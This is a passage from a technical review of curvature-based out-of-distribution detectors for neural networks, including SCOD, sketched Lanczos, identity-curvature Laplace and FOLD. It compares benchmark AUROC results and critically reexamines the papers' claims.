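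### Sketching the Fisher matrix in one pass

Even finding the top eigenvectors is difficult at this scale. One network that Sharma and colleagues tested had 11.2 million weights and two outputs, and was trained on 30,000 images. Storing the factor $L$ for every image would take 2.7 terabytes.

SCOD uses matrix sketching, which multiplies a large matrix by random matrices with few rows and stores only the products. If $\Omega$ and $\Psi$ are two such random matrices, the sketch consists of $\Omega G$ and $\Psi G$. Since $G$ is a sum over training examples,

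$$\Omega G = \sum_n (\Omega L_n)\, L_n^\top,$$

and the same holds for $\Psi G$. The algorithm can process one example at a time, add its contribution and discard its gradients. One pass through the data is enough, and computing the product in brackets first avoids ever forming a matrix with $P \times P$ entries, where $P$ is the number of weights.

The rows of $\Omega G$ are random mixtures of the rows of $G$. Steep directions dominate these mixtures, so the space the mixtures span contains good approximations to the top eigenvectors. The second sketch provides an estimate of how $G$ acts within that space without another pass through the data. Solving a small eigenvalue problem then gives the approximate eigenvectors.

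The two sketches together have $T$ rows. Sharma and colleagues follow a 2017 analysis by Tropp and colleagues, who recommend at least $T = 6k + 4$ rows to recover $k$ eigenvectors, with a third of $T - 1$ going to $\Omega$. This gives $2k + 1$ rows in the first sketch and $4k + 3$ in the second. The extra rows are necessary because random mixtures capture the leading directions imperfectly. To save memory, SCOD builds the random matrices from random sign changes, a cosine transform and a random choice of rows, so it stores about $2P + T$ numbers for them instead of $TP$.

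For the network with 11.2 million weights, $T = 46$ and $k = 7$, so SCOD kept 7 of up to 60,000 directions. The sketch took up about 2 gigabytes, and processing all 30,000 images took less than half an hour on a consumer graphics card. Unlike K-FAC, SCOD does not treat the layers separately, so each direction can combine weights from anywhere in the network.

The guarantee that truncation never lowers the score assumes exact eigenvectors, but sketching only estimates them. If an estimated eigenvector has a component along a flat direction, the formula subtracts too much in that direction, and an unfamiliar input can score lower than it should.

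### SCOD in six domains

Sharma and colleagues tested SCOD on three regression and three classification tasks:

- Wine: predict the quality of red wines from chemical measurements. The OOD inputs are white wines.
- Rotated MNIST: predict the angle of a rotated handwritten 2. The OOD inputs are angles outside the training range and other digits.
- TaxiNet: estimate an aircraft's position and heading on a runway from a wing-mounted camera. The training images come from a flight simulator set to a clear morning, and the OOD images show clouds or later times of day.
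- Binary MNIST: tell 0s from 1s. The OOD inputs are other digits and clothing pictures.
- MNIST: classify the digits 0 to 4. The OOD inputs are the digits 5 to 9 and clothing pictures.
- CIFAR-10: classify the first five classes with a pretrained DenseNet-121. The OOD images come from Tiny ImageNet.

The baselines were local ensembles, a K-FAC Laplace approximation with sampled predictions, a deep ensemble of five networks, and the entropy of the trained network's output. The regression networks predict only a mean, so the entropy baseline does not exist for them and counts as an AUROC of 50%. The table gives the AUROC values.

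| Task | SCOD, all layers | SCOD, later layers | Local ensembles | K-FAC Laplace | Deep ensemble | Output entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wine | 96.6% | 96.3% | 93.3% | 94.5% | 87.0% | 50% |
| Rotated MNIST | 90.9% | 95.2% | 67.7% | 77.9% | 78.8% | 50% |
| TaxiNet | 99.5% | 100.0% | 84.2% | 99.4% | 100.0% | 50% |
| Binary MNIST | 98.3% | 98.5% | 97.4% | 97.2% | 98.2% | 97.2% |
| MNIST | 96.3% | 96.4% | 95.7% | 95.7% | 96.5% | 95.8% |
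| CIFAR-10 | 90.8% | 93.2% | 91.9% | 92.0% | not tested | 92.2% |

SCOD is most convincing on regression, where it beat the other post-hoc methods on all three tasks and the deep ensemble on two. On classification, even the better version of SCOD gained only 0.6 to 1.3 percentage points over output entropy. The paper's confidence intervals come from resampling the test inputs, so they do not measure variation between training runs.

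The K-FAC baseline is weaker than it might have been. Sharma and colleagues had to make its Gaussian much narrower to get accurate predictions from sampled weights, especially for classification. Weights sampled from a very narrow Gaussian give nearly the same predictions as the trained network. Consistent with this, the K-FAC results on all three classification tasks are within 0.2 points of those for the output entropy.

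The large gap between SCOD and local ensembles on Rotated MNIST is harder to explain, because both methods used 50 eigenvectors and have nearly the same formula. Sharma and colleagues suggest that sketching gives better eigenvectors than estimating the Hessian from small batches of data, but on this task their version of local ensembles used the full training set for every Hessian product. The gap might come from SCOD's use of the Fisher matrix instead of the Hessian, but Miani and colleagues found almost no difference between Hessian and GGN versions of local ensembles on networks of similar size.

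Using more eigenvectors improved detection on Rotated MNIST, with diminishing returns. For a given $k$, a larger sketch made little difference once $T$ reached $6k + 4$. The prior precision also had little effect unless it was very high, as expected if the retained eigenvalues are much larger than $\tau$. In that case, the truncated formula subtracts the retained directions almost completely and gives every other direction the same variance, so SCOD ranks regression inputs almost exactly as local ensembles do with $m = k$.

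On CIFAR-10, SCOD with all layers had an AUROC of 90.8%, lower than the 92.2% for the entropy of the output. Restricting SCOD to the last 15% of the layers raised its AUROC to 93.2%. Sharma and colleagues suggest that early layers detect generic patterns found in all natural images, so their curvature is of little use for identifying unfamiliar images. But the restricted version also used a larger sketch and kept 30 eigenvectors instead of 12, because having fewer weights left more room in memory.

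Another experiment kept the sketch size fixed and varied only the share of layers. An intermediate share worked best for SVHN and Tiny ImageNet. For the five CIFAR-10 classes left out of the sketch, the final linear layer alone worked best, which is unsurprising since the pretrained network had learned to separate all ten classes. So restricting the layers helps even when the sketch size stays the same. Sharma and colleagues note that this may be partly because sketching errors are larger for a larger matrix, so the exact curvature of the early layers may still be informative.

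The advantage over output entropy also depends on the measure. Output entropy had a higher area under the precision-recall curve (0.917, against 0.905 for the restricted version), which reflects the fraction of flagged inputs that are OOD. The restricted version took 57 milliseconds per image and the full version 141, compared with 11 for the network alone.

### Lanczos and its rounding errors

SCOD and local ensembles both store $k$ vectors with one entry per weight, or $Pk$ numbers in total. Miani and colleagues propose sketched Lanczos uncertainty (SLU), which computes almost the same score as local ensembles but stores a compressed version of these vectors. SLU also replaces the Hessian with the GGN, which cannot have negative curvature.

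The Lanczos algorithm starts with a random vector $v_1$ of length 1. At each step it multiplies the latest vector by $G$, subtracts the components along the last two vectors, and rescales the result to length 1:

$$v_{j+1} \;\propto\; G v_j - a_j v_j - b_j v_{j-1}.$$

Repeated multiplication by $G$ amplifies the steep directions, so after $k$ steps the vectors approximately span the space of the top eigenvectors. The coefficients $a_j$ and $b_j$ make each new vector orthogonal to the previous two. Because $G$ is symmetric, the new vector is also orthogonal to all the earlier ones in exact arithmetic, so the algorithm needs only three vectors in memory at a time.

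On a real computer, rounding errors spoil this. Once the vectors closely approximate a top eigenvector, the errors bring that direction back into later vectors, and the algorithm finds it again. Miani and colleagues showed this on a network with about 44,000 weights, where several of the 40 computed eigenvectors were copies of the same true eigenvector. A score that subtracted each copy separately would be badly wrong. In the two-weight model, subtracting the direction $w_1$ twice would give a squared score of $1 - 1 - 1 = -1$ at $(1,0)$.

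The standard remedy is to make each new vector orthogonal to all the earlier ones. Madras and colleagues do this twice per step, but it requires keeping all $k$ vectors in memory. Running the simple algorithm and orthogonalizing everything at the end also works, because the vectors span nearly the right space even when they are far from orthogonal. In the network with 44,000 weights, the projections onto the top ten directions from the simple and the careful versions differed by 0.03 in operator norm, where 0 means identical and 1 is the largest possible difference. This method also requires storing all the vectors.

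### Sketching before orthogonalizing

SLU compresses each Lanczos vector as soon as the algorithm produces it. It multiplies the vector by a random matrix $S$ with $s$ rows, which reduces it from $P$ numbers to $s$, and discards the original. It then orthogonalizes the compressed vectors.

The order of these two operations barely matters because orthogonalization depends only on inner products. Let $V$ be the matrix of Lanczos vectors and $U$ an orthonormal basis of the space they span. For any gradient $v$, the squared length of its projection onto that space is

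$$\|U^\top v\|^2 = (V^\top v)^\top (V^\top V)^{-1} (V^\top v).$$

The right-hand side contains only inner products between the Lanczos vectors and between them and the gradient. With high probability, a random sketch of sufficient size preserves the length of every linear combination of these vectors to within a small relative error $\varepsilon$, and therefore nearly preserves their inner products. Replacing $V$ with $SV$ and $v$ with $Sv$ then gives almost the same result, and orthogonalizing the short vectors is equivalent to making this replacement.

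With $U_S$ as the orthonormal basis of the short vectors, the score is

$$\mathrm{SLU}(x) = \|J(x)\|_F^2 - \|U_S^\top S J(x)^\top\|_F^2.$$

The first term is exact, and only the second uses the sketch. For one output, the required sketch size is proportional to $k/\varepsilon^2$, up to logarithmic factors. Storing $k$ short vectors therefore takes on the order of $k^2/\varepsilon^2$ numbers instead of $Pk$, and this storage grows only logarithmically with the number of weights $P$. For $C$ outputs, the guarantee requires a sketch $C$ times as large.

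Miani and colleagues used $k = 81$ and $s = 10{,}000$ for a small ResNet with 272,378 weights, trained on CIFAR-10. Storing 81 full vectors would take 22 million numbers, or 88 megabytes. The short vectors take 810,000 numbers, or 3.2 megabytes, a reduction by a factor of 27. Storing the random signs that define $S$ in the same format would add 272,378 numbers.

The lemma in Miani and colleagues bounds the score's error by $\varepsilon$ times the squared length of the *whole* gradient. This is a weaker guarantee than the accuracy they describe, which is up to a factor of $1 \pm \varepsilon$. For a familiar input, the score can be a small difference between two large numbers. In the two-weight model, the squared gradient length at $(10,0)$ is 100 and the correct score is 0. An error of 1% of the squared length could raise the score to 1, as high as at the unfamiliar input $(0,1)$.

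At the sketch sizes used in practice, the guaranteed error is much larger than 1%. Miani and colleagues estimate $\varepsilon \approx \sqrt{kC/s}$, ignoring logarithms, which gives 0.28 for the ResNet with ten outputs. Actual errors may be far smaller, but the theory does not establish that. Guaranteeing an error of 1% would require a sketch of about 8 million numbers per vector, more than the network has weights. The approach is better suited to large networks, because the required sketch size hardly grows with the number of weights.

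A variant first runs the careful version of Lanczos for a few steps and stores the resulting vectors in full. It then subtracts their part of $G$ and runs the sketched version on the rest. This makes the calculation more stable, but each full vector adds $P$ numbers to memory.

### Detection at a fixed memory budget

Miani and colleagues compared the methods at a memory budget of $3P$ numbers, which is enough for three eigenvectors in local ensembles, SCOD or a low-rank Laplace approximation, or for three networks in a deep ensemble. SLU compresses the directions it stores, so it could keep 81 for the ResNet and 30 for a vision transformer with 197 million weights. The count excludes the random signs that SLU stores, which would bring its total for the ResNet to about $4P$. But it also excludes the memory that SCOD needs for its sketch before deployment, which is $22P$ for three eigenvectors.

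The table gives AUROC values, averaged over three to ten trained networks for all methods except the ensemble. KMNIST contains handwritten Japanese characters, and the held-out faces have eyeglasses, a moustache or a beard. Low-rank Laplace scored the same as local ensembles in every row.

| ID data / OOD data | SLU | Local ensembles (GGN) | SCOD | Diagonal Laplace | Deep ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
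| MNIST / Fashion-MNIST | 26% | 27% | 27% | 94% | 94% |
| MNIST / KMNIST | 42% | 30% | 31% | 98% | 96% |
| Fashion-MNIST / MNIST | 94% | 80% | 84% | 68% | 92% |
| CIFAR-10 / SVHN | 76% | 67% | 68% | 55% | 46% |
| CIFAR-10 / CIFAR-100 | 54% | 54% | 54% | 52% | 51% |
| Faces / food | 95% | 93% | 94% | 80% | 88% |
| Faces / held-out faces | 72% | 67% | 68% | 52% | 63% |

In most of these comparisons, keeping more directions helped more than the sketching error hurt. On CIFAR-10 against SVHN, SLU scored eight percentage points higher than SCOD. With a budget of $10P$, SCOD improved to 75% while SLU stayed at 76%, so the benefit is largest when memory is very limited. On CIFAR-100, the near-OOD set, every method was close to chance.

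All the low-rank methods failed on the MNIST classifier, usually scoring clothing *lower* than digits. Two features of this network may be responsible. Its 20 hidden units use tanh, which flattens out for large inputs, so a picture with many bright pixels can produce a short gradient. The edges of MNIST images are also almost always black, so the training data barely determine the weights attached to those pixels. Diagonal Laplace gives these weights much more variance than the rest, and clothing depends on them because it fills more of the frame. The low-rank scores instead weight all directions equally except the few they remove, including moderately steep ones that ordinary digits depend on.

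For the vision transformer, Miani and colleagues held out ten ImageNet classes as OOD data and reported results for eight. SLU had the highest AUROC on seven of them, between 56% and 83%, but reached only 37% on the eighth, odometers. Miani and colleagues omitted the other two classes, and five of the 19 kinds of image corruption on CIFAR-10, because no method reached 50% on them. The published averages therefore make all the methods look somewhat better than they were.

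Miani and colleagues also left a softmax baseline out of the comparison because it does not apply to their face classifier, which predicts several yes-or-no attributes at once. But it applies to the other four classifiers and might well have beaten SLU on some of them. On CIFAR-10 against SVHN, SLU reached 76% with a network that was 91% accurate, whereas softmax entropy had reached 79% with the less accurate network of Immer and colleagues.

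## Tests of whether the fitted curvature helps

A curvature-based detector can work for reasons unrelated to which weights the training data determined. Its score also depends on the network's confidence, the length of its feature vectors and the sensitivity of its outputs to the weights, all of which can differ between ID and OOD inputs. The most direct check is to remove the training curvature and see whether detection gets worse. *Identity Curvature Laplace Approximation for Improved Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Zhdanov, Dereka and Kolesnikov, 2023) did this for last-layer Laplace, and detection mostly stayed the same or improved.

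### Last-layer Laplace without its curvature

The standard version gives the final layer's weights the precision matrix $G + \tau I$. The Identity Curvature Laplace Approximation (ICLA) keeps only $\tau I$, so every weight has the same variance, $1/\tau$. In the two-weight model with $\tau = 1$, the output variance is then 1 at both the familiar input $(1,0)$ and the unfamiliar input $(0,1)$, so it no longer distinguishes them.

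Curvature still affects the choice of prior precision, $\tau$. The algorithm fits a diagonal curvature estimate to validation images, finds the $\tau$ that maximises the evidence, and then sets the curvature to zero. This gave $\tau = 2.76$ for CIFAR-10 and 3.06 for CIFAR-100. A variant, ICLA-zero, skips the curvature fit. Without curvature, the evidence contains no penalty for a wide prior and keeps rising as $\tau$ approaches zero, so the resulting $\tau$ depends on when the optimiser stops.

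Zhdanov and colleagues used the CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-200 benchmarks of OpenOOD, with a ResNet-18 and three random seeds. They compared ICLA with last-layer Laplace based on the GGN, K-FAC and the empirical Fisher matrix, which uses the data set's labels. They used the evidence to choose $\tau$ for every method. The table gives the mean AUROC and standard deviation in percent. A dagger marks results whose mean ± one standard deviation overlaps with ICLA's.

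| Method | CIFAR-10 near | CIFAR-10 far | CIFAR-100 near | CIFAR-100 far | ImageNet-200 near | ImageNet-200 far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 88.03 ± 0.25 | 90.73 ± 0.43 | 80.27 ± 0.11 | 77.76 ± 0.44 | 83.34 ± 0.06 | 90.13 ± 0.09 |
| K-FAC | 88.02 ± 0.28 | 90.73 ± 0.52 | 80.30 ± 0.13 | 77.77 ± 0.53 | 81.73 ± 0.10 † | 88.94 ± 0.14 |
| GGN | 88.94 ± 0.30 | 91.54 ± 0.36 | 81.44 ± 0.09 † | 80.00 ± 0.45 † | 81.84 ± 0.10 † | 89.39 ± 0.15 † |
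| Empirical Fisher | 89.54 ± 0.36 † | 92.09 ± 0.30 † | 81.66 ± 0.10 | 80.17 ± 0.83 † | 81.86 ± 0.11 † | 89.45 ± 0.14 † |
| ICLA | 90.01 ± 0.21 | 92.50 ± 0.38 | 81.45 ± 0.10 | 80.79 ± 0.46 | 81.88 ± 0.10 | 89.45 ± 0.14 |
| ICLA-zero | 90.56 ± 0.23 | 93.18 ± 0.45 † | 81.38 ± 0.28 † | 82.49 ± 0.60 | 80.70 ± 0.10 | 89.82 ± 0.11 |

The paper states that ICLA beat the other Laplace versions in five of six comparisons. In the reported results, it won four, tied with the empirical Fisher version on ImageNet-200 far-OOD, and lost to it on CIFAR-100 near-OOD. None of its wins over the empirical Fisher version exceeds the spread, and only the two CIFAR-10 wins over the GGN version do. So there is limited evidence that removing the curvature improves detection, but no sign that keeping it helps on these benchmarks.

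On the CIFAR benchmarks, K-FAC and MSP differ by at most 0.03 percentage points. The K-FAC Gaussian was evidently so narrow that averaging over it barely changed the ranking of inputs.

On ImageNet-200, every Laplace version did worse than MSP, and ICLA scored 1.5 points lower than MSP on near-OOD images. Some of this gap may come from testing the methods on different networks. The MSP figures match OpenOOD's published results to the second decimal, so Zhdanov and colleagues may have copied them instead of running MSP on their own networks.

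### A temperature set by feature length

We can work out what ICLA computes. If the final layer's weights for class $c$ are $w_c$, the logit is $w_c^\top \phi(x)$. With a variance of $1/\tau$ for every weight, each logit has the same variance:

$$v(x) = \frac{\|\phi(x)\|^2}{\tau}.$$

(A bias with the same prior would add $1/\tau$.) The multi-class probit approximation then divides every logit by the same number,

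$$T(x) = \sqrt{1 + \frac{\pi\, \|\phi(x)\|^2}{8\tau}},$$

before applying softmax. ICLA is therefore temperature scaling with a separate temperature for each input, set by the length of its feature vector. The predicted class stays the same. The training data affect the result only through the trained network and the single number $\tau$.

Suppose $\tau = 1$ and there are two classes, with logits of 10 and 0. Ordinary softmax gives the first class a probability of 99.995%, however long the feature vector is. If the feature vector has length 5, the temperature is 3.29 and the probability falls to 95.4%. If it has length 10, the temperature is 6.35 and the probability falls to 82.9%. The lower confidence makes sense because a long feature vector that produces the same logit as a short one is less aligned with the class's weight vector.

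Doubling both the feature vector and its logits has little effect. With logits of 20 and 0 and a length of 10, the probability is 95.9%, almost the same as for 10 and 0 with a length of 5. For long feature vectors, the length cancels and the scaled logits approach

$$\sqrt{\frac{8\tau}{\pi}}\; \frac{w_c^\top \phi(x)}{\|\phi(x)\|}.$$

ICLA then ranks inputs by how well the *direction* of their features matches the classes. When $\tau$ is very large, the temperature is close to 1 and ICLA becomes MSP.

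On CIFAR-10, detection got worse as $\tau$ increased. Near-OOD AUROC was 90.31% with $\tau = 1$, 89.89% with 3, 89.06% with 5 and 88.84% with 7, approaching MSP's 88.03%. Far-OOD AUROC fell from 92.20% to 90.86% over the same range. Zhdanov and colleagues present these results as a reason to optimise $\tau$, but maximising the evidence gave $\tau = 2.76$, even though $\tau = 1$ detected OOD inputs better.

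### Width and direction changed together

Dropping $G$ from $G + \tau I$ removes the distinction between steep and flat directions, but it also widens the Gaussian, because $G$ can only add precision. ICLA therefore differs from the GGN version in two ways. On near-OOD images for CIFAR-10, their results differed by 1.07 points. Changing $\tau$ from 7 to 1 moved ICLA's result by 1.47 points, so width alone could explain the difference.

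A cleaner test would replace $G$ with a multiple of the identity matrix that keeps the average variance the same, or tune $\tau$ separately for each version on the same validation data. With a smaller $\tau$, the GGN version might do as well as ICLA or better.

The empirical Fisher version is a weak test of curvature for a different reason. As with L2M, the gradients for the true labels nearly vanish in a well-fitted network, so the matrix adds little precision in most directions. This version is then already close to ICLA. Their expected calibration errors, in percentage points, support this:

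| ID data | K-FAC | GGN | Empirical Fisher | ICLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2.75 | 1.23 | 10.80 | 15.15 |
| CIFAR-100 | 6.47 | 19.11 | 61.84 | 65.11 |
| ImageNet-200 | 1.77 | 3.54 | 4.78 | 4.77 |

These figures contradict the paper's claim that ICLA maintains calibration. On CIFAR-100, the calibration error is 65 points and comes from low confidence, so the average confidence is at most 35%, although the network is right far more often. High temperatures lower confidence in this way. Poor calibration does not prevent good detection, and a user could use ICLA only as a detection score and report the trained network's own probabilities.

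Removing the curvature saves little computation when the detector runs. ICLA took 4.65 seconds to process 1,000 batches of 64 CIFAR-10 images, and the other versions took 4.69 to 5.11. The paper lists a setup time of 0.02 seconds for ICLA and about 20 seconds for the others. The 0.02 seconds can't include the curvature fit that ICLA uses to choose $\tau$, so it is realistic only for ICLA-zero.

### The class-separability explanation

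Zhdanov and colleagues attribute ICLA's results to a mismatch between the curvature and the arrangement of classes in feature space. The empirical Fisher matrix has a few extremely large eigenvalues and many small ones. They argue that such a matrix poorly describes the variation between well-separated classes.

They measured class separation by averaging the cosine similarity between feature vectors from different classes, with lower values meaning better separation. They trained networks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and two five-class subsets of CIFAR-100. One subset took its classes from unrelated groups such as flowers, insects and food containers, and the other contained five kinds of tree. ICLA's advantage over last-layer Laplace was larger on CIFAR-10 and the unrelated classes, where separation was better, than on CIFAR-100 and the trees.

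Four data sets are weak evidence of a trend, but a second experiment adds some support. Zhdanov and colleagues started with the unrelated classes, replaced them with trees one at a time, and trained a new network after each change. By the end, last-layer Laplace detected OOD images better than ICLA. This is the clearest case in the paper where the fitted curvature appears to help.

Feature length, rather than curvature, could explain the results. ICLA largely discards length, which should help if length is mostly noise and hurt if it carries information about familiar inputs. Whether this helps or hurts could differ between easily separated classes and similar trees. The experiments don't distinguish the two explanations because no version changes the influence of feature length while keeping the Laplace approximation the same.

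Zhdanov and colleagues also tried to make the curvature more even during training. Their Fisher penalty adds the length of each batch's average gradient to the loss. As they strengthened the penalty, the gap between ICLA and last-layer Laplace disappeared on CIFAR-100 and on the five unrelated classes. They also tested adaptive sharpness-aware minimisation (ASAM), which searches for weights whose neighbours also have a low loss.

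| CIFAR-10 network | Laplace, near | Laplace, far | ICLA's lead, near | ICLA's lead, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher penalty | 89.37% | 91.91% | 0.62 points | 0.60 points |
| ASAM | 91.92% | 93.88% | 0.40 points | 0.10 points |

Whether the Fisher penalty narrowed the gap here depends on whether the results in this table use the GGN or the empirical Fisher version, which the paper does not specify. Without the penalty, ICLA led the GGN version by 1.07 and 0.96 points but the empirical Fisher version by only 0.47 and 0.41. The paper's curvature analysis uses the empirical Fisher matrix. If the results in this table do too, the penalty widened the gap.

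With ASAM, ordinary last-layer Laplace reached a higher near-OOD AUROC than any version without ASAM, including ICLA-zero. This suggests that a change in training can matter more than the choice of curvature matrix. But Zhdanov and colleagues do not report MSP for the ASAM networks, so the improvement may have little to do with Laplace. ASAM also requires retraining the network.

### Higher curvature on OOD inputs

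On the CIFAR-10 benchmark, Park and colleagues found that the largest eigenvalue of the loss's Hessian at test inputs rose from ID to near-OOD to far-OOD images. The order was the same on the other benchmarks, but the differences were smaller.

The paper does not state which loss it used for these measurements or how it labelled the OOD images. Cross-entropy needs a label, and an OOD image has no correct label among the network's classes. The choice of label can affect the result because the Hessian contains the network's own curvature weighted by the derivative of the loss with respect to the outputs. With arbitrary labels, that derivative would usually be large on OOD images and small on correctly classified ID images, so part of the difference between them could come from the labels.

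Another of their measurements, the feature Hessian, avoids the problem. It contains the second derivatives of the loss with respect to the final feature vector instead of the weights. Cross-entropy equals $\log \sum_c e^{f_c}$ minus the logit of the labelled class. That logit is linear in the features, so its second derivative is zero and the feature Hessian is the same for every label. The table gives both measures as multiples of their values on ID images.

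| ID data | Largest eigenvalue, near-OOD | Largest eigenvalue, far-OOD | Feature-Hessian trace, near-OOD | Feature-Hessian trace, far-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 6.1 | 16.9 | 7.3 | 8.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | 2.2 | 7.4 | 2.6 | 2.3 |
| ImageNet-200 | 1.7 | 3.0 | 2.4 | 3.0 |
| ImageNet-1K | 1.7 | 2.8 | 1.7 | 2.3 |

(For ImageNet-200, the far-OOD ratios use all three far-OOD data sets. The averages in the paper's summary leave out one of them, iNaturalist.)

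The feature Hessian is larger on OOD images in every case, so the basic finding does not depend on the labels. But the trace does not always rise with the severity of the shift, contrary to what Park and colleagues claim. On CIFAR-100, it was higher for near-OOD images than for far-OOD ones.

Much of this pattern may reflect lower confidence. For a binary classifier, the second derivative of the loss with respect to the logit is $p(1-p)$, which is 0.0099 at 99% confidence and 0.16 at 80%. A drop from 99% to 80% thus multiplies the curvature by about 16 even if the Jacobian does not change. Park and colleagues plot the weight-space curvature of individual images, but they do not report its AUROC or compare images with equal confidence, so it is unclear how much the curvature would add to MSP.

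### What FOLD measures

Park and colleagues turned the feature Hessian into a detector called FOLD. Its score is the trace of the Hessian of $\log \sum_c e^{f_c}$ with respect to the features. For a linear final layer with weight vectors $w_c$ and predicted probabilities $p_c$, the chain rule gives

$$S_{\text{FOLD}}(x) = \sum_c p_c\, \|w_c - \bar w\|^2, \qquad \bar w = \sum_c p_c\, w_c.$$

The score is the variance of the class weight vectors, with each class weighted by its predicted probability. It is zero if the network assigns all its probability to one class, and high if the network divides its probability between classes whose weight vectors are far apart.

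With two classes, the formula reduces to

$$S_{\text{FOLD}}(x) = p(1-p)\, \|w_1 - w_2\|^2.$$

For $w_1 = (1,0)$ and $w_2 = (-1,0)$, the score is 1 at a probability of 50% and 0.36 at 90%. The distance between the weight vectors is the same for every input, so FOLD and MSP rank inputs in the same order when they use the same probabilities.

FOLD and MSP can rank inputs differently once there are three classes. Suppose the weight vectors are $(0,0)$ for cats, $(1,0)$ for dogs and $(4,0)$ for trucks. FOLD gives a score of 0.25 to an input whose predicted probability is split evenly between cat and dog, and 4 to one split evenly between cat and truck. MSP is 50% for both. FOLD's ranking is reasonable if ordinary ambiguous images mostly involve similar classes.

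FOLD does not use a posterior over weights. If more training examples were added but the trained weights stayed the same, its scores would not change, whereas the Laplace approximation would become more certain in the directions those examples constrain. FOLD therefore measures uncertainty about the label under one set of weights. It uses curvature, but not to estimate how well the training data determine the weights.

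Park and colleagues also prove that the expected score is higher on OOD data in a simplified two-class problem with Gaussian features. They assume that the average logit is no further from zero on OOD data than on ID data, meaning that the classifier is on average no more decisive on OOD inputs. With two classes, the score is a function of confidence anyway. If the OOD features lay in the same direction as the ID features but further out, the inequality would reverse.

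### Partial normalization of the features

Before computing the score, FOLD rescales the feature vector $h$:

$$\tilde h = \frac{h}{\|h\|^{\alpha}}, \qquad 0 < \alpha \leq 1.$$

With $\alpha = 1$, every feature vector has length 1, while smaller values of $\alpha$ keep some of the differences in length. Apart from the treatment of biases, this scaling divides the logits by $\|h\|^\alpha$, so it also sets a temperature from feature length. When feature vectors are long, ICLA with $\tau = \pi/8 \approx 0.39$ gives nearly the same probabilities as $\alpha = 1$.

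Park and colleagues also applied the same normalization to MSP, so its effect can be separated from that of the FOLD score. The next table combines their results with those of Zhdanov and colleagues. The Laplace and ICLA rows are calculated from the near-OOD and far-OOD averages, weighted by the number of data sets in each group. "Partial normalization" means the best result with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1.

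| Method | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet-200 |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 89.83% | 87.41% |
| MSP, partial normalization | 91.92% | 88.31% |
| MSP, full normalization | 92.01% | 87.65% |
| FOLD, no normalization | 89.72% | 87.81% |
| FOLD, partial normalization | 92.42% | 88.65% |
| FOLD, full normalization | 92.46% | 62.23% |
| Last-layer Laplace, GGN | 90.7% | 86.4% |
| ICLA | 91.7% | 86.4% |
| ICLA-zero | 92.3% | 86.2% |

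Without normalization, FOLD did slightly worse than MSP on CIFAR-10. Normalization raised MSP by 2.2 points, and switching from normalized MSP to FOLD added only 0.45 more. On ImageNet-200, partial normalization raised MSP by 0.9 points, and FOLD added 0.34. Park and colleagues do not report the spread between training runs for these results. Differences of a few tenths of a point on CIFAR-10 are about as large as the standard deviations that Zhdanov and colleagues reported on the same benchmark.

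The CIFAR-10 results also fit the interpretation of ICLA as a temperature set by feature length. ICLA and ICLA-zero come within 0.4 points of fully normalized MSP, which has no Gaussian over weights. The agreement is worse on ImageNet-200, where ICLA scores below even ordinary MSP, but that comparison is less reliable because the networks may differ.

Full normalization caused FOLD to fail on ImageNet-200, with an AUROC of 62%, while MSP still reached 87.65%. Very short feature vectors produce small logits and almost equal probabilities for all 200 classes. FOLD's score is then close to the ordinary variance of the weight vectors, which is the same for every input. The small remaining differences depend partly on which classes have unusual weight vectors. MSP can still rank the inputs by their highest probability, even if it is only slightly above the others.

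Comparing FOLD with the trace of the Hessian with respect to the *logits* shows where the weight vectors help, because this trace, $1 - \sum_c p_c^2$, ignores how far apart the classes are. The trace scored 92.52% on CIFAR-10, 81.27% on CIFAR-100, 86.35% on ImageNet-200 and 84.10% on ImageNet-1K. FOLD's scores differed by −0.06, +0.67, +2.30 and +1.64 points respectively. Distances between classes thus seem more useful when there are many classes, although MSP with partial normalization also beat the logit Hessian on ImageNet-200.

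### Choosing the amount of normalization

FOLD's AUROC averaged 87.20% over the four OpenOOD benchmarks, compared with 86.23% for a nearest-neighbour detector, which measures distance to training features, and 84.35% for MSP. Park and colleagues call this version "fixed $\alpha$", but they chose $\alpha$ separately for each benchmark using OOD validation images. OpenOOD's rules allow this tuning, but it relies on information that a user may not have.

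AutoFOLD chooses $\alpha$ from ID images alone. For each validation image, it creates an artificial OOD example by setting the correct class's logit to minus infinity, which removes that class from the softmax. It then picks the $\alpha$ that best separates the original images from these artificial examples.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-200 | ImageNet-1K | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
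| MSP | 89.83% | 78.60% | 87.41% | 81.55% | 84.35% |
| Nearest neighbours | 92.19% | 81.66% | 88.52% | 82.55% | 86.23% |
| FOLD | 92.46% | 81.94% | 88.65% | 85.74% | 87.20% |
| AutoFOLD | 92.46% | 79.76% | 88.37% | 84.38% | 86.24% |

Automatic tuning removed FOLD's lead over nearest neighbours. AUROC fell most on CIFAR-100, by 2.2 points. One likely weakness is that a masked copy keeps the feature vector of a real ID image, including its length, so the copies contain no information about how the feature lengths of OOD images differ. Yet $\alpha$ controls how much feature length affects the score.

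The 1.63-point improvement reported in the paper's abstract is for FOLD combined with ReAct, a method that caps unusually large activations. The combination averaged 87.91%, compared with 86.28% for ReAct alone. With automatic tuning, the combination reached only 86.15%.

Park and colleagues propose FOLD partly because Laplace-based detectors and SCOD require a lot of computation, but their experiments don't include these or any other detectors that use training curvature. FOLD needs little more than a forward pass, so it is almost certainly faster than SCOD, but its accuracy relative to these detectors is unknown.

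### Fisher-Rao sensitivity

A related detector measures how much a small change in the weights would alter the prediction at the test input. *Fisher-Rao Sensitivity for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Neural Networks* (Nguyen, Bertrand and colleagues, 2026) uses the trace of the Fisher information matrix for this and reports that the trace is higher on OOD inputs. The paper derives a product of two familiar signals, feature magnitude and output uncertainty.

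For the last layer, the derivation takes only a few steps. The gradient of $\log p_y$ with respect to the final weights is $(e_y - p)\,\phi^\top$, where $e_y$ is a vector with a 1 for class $y$ and zeros elsewhere. Its squared length is $\|e_y - p\|^2\, \|\phi\|^2$. Averaging over labels drawn from the predicted probabilities gives

$$\mathrm{Tr}(F_x) = \|\phi(x)\|^2 \Big(1 - \sum_c p_c^2\Big).$$

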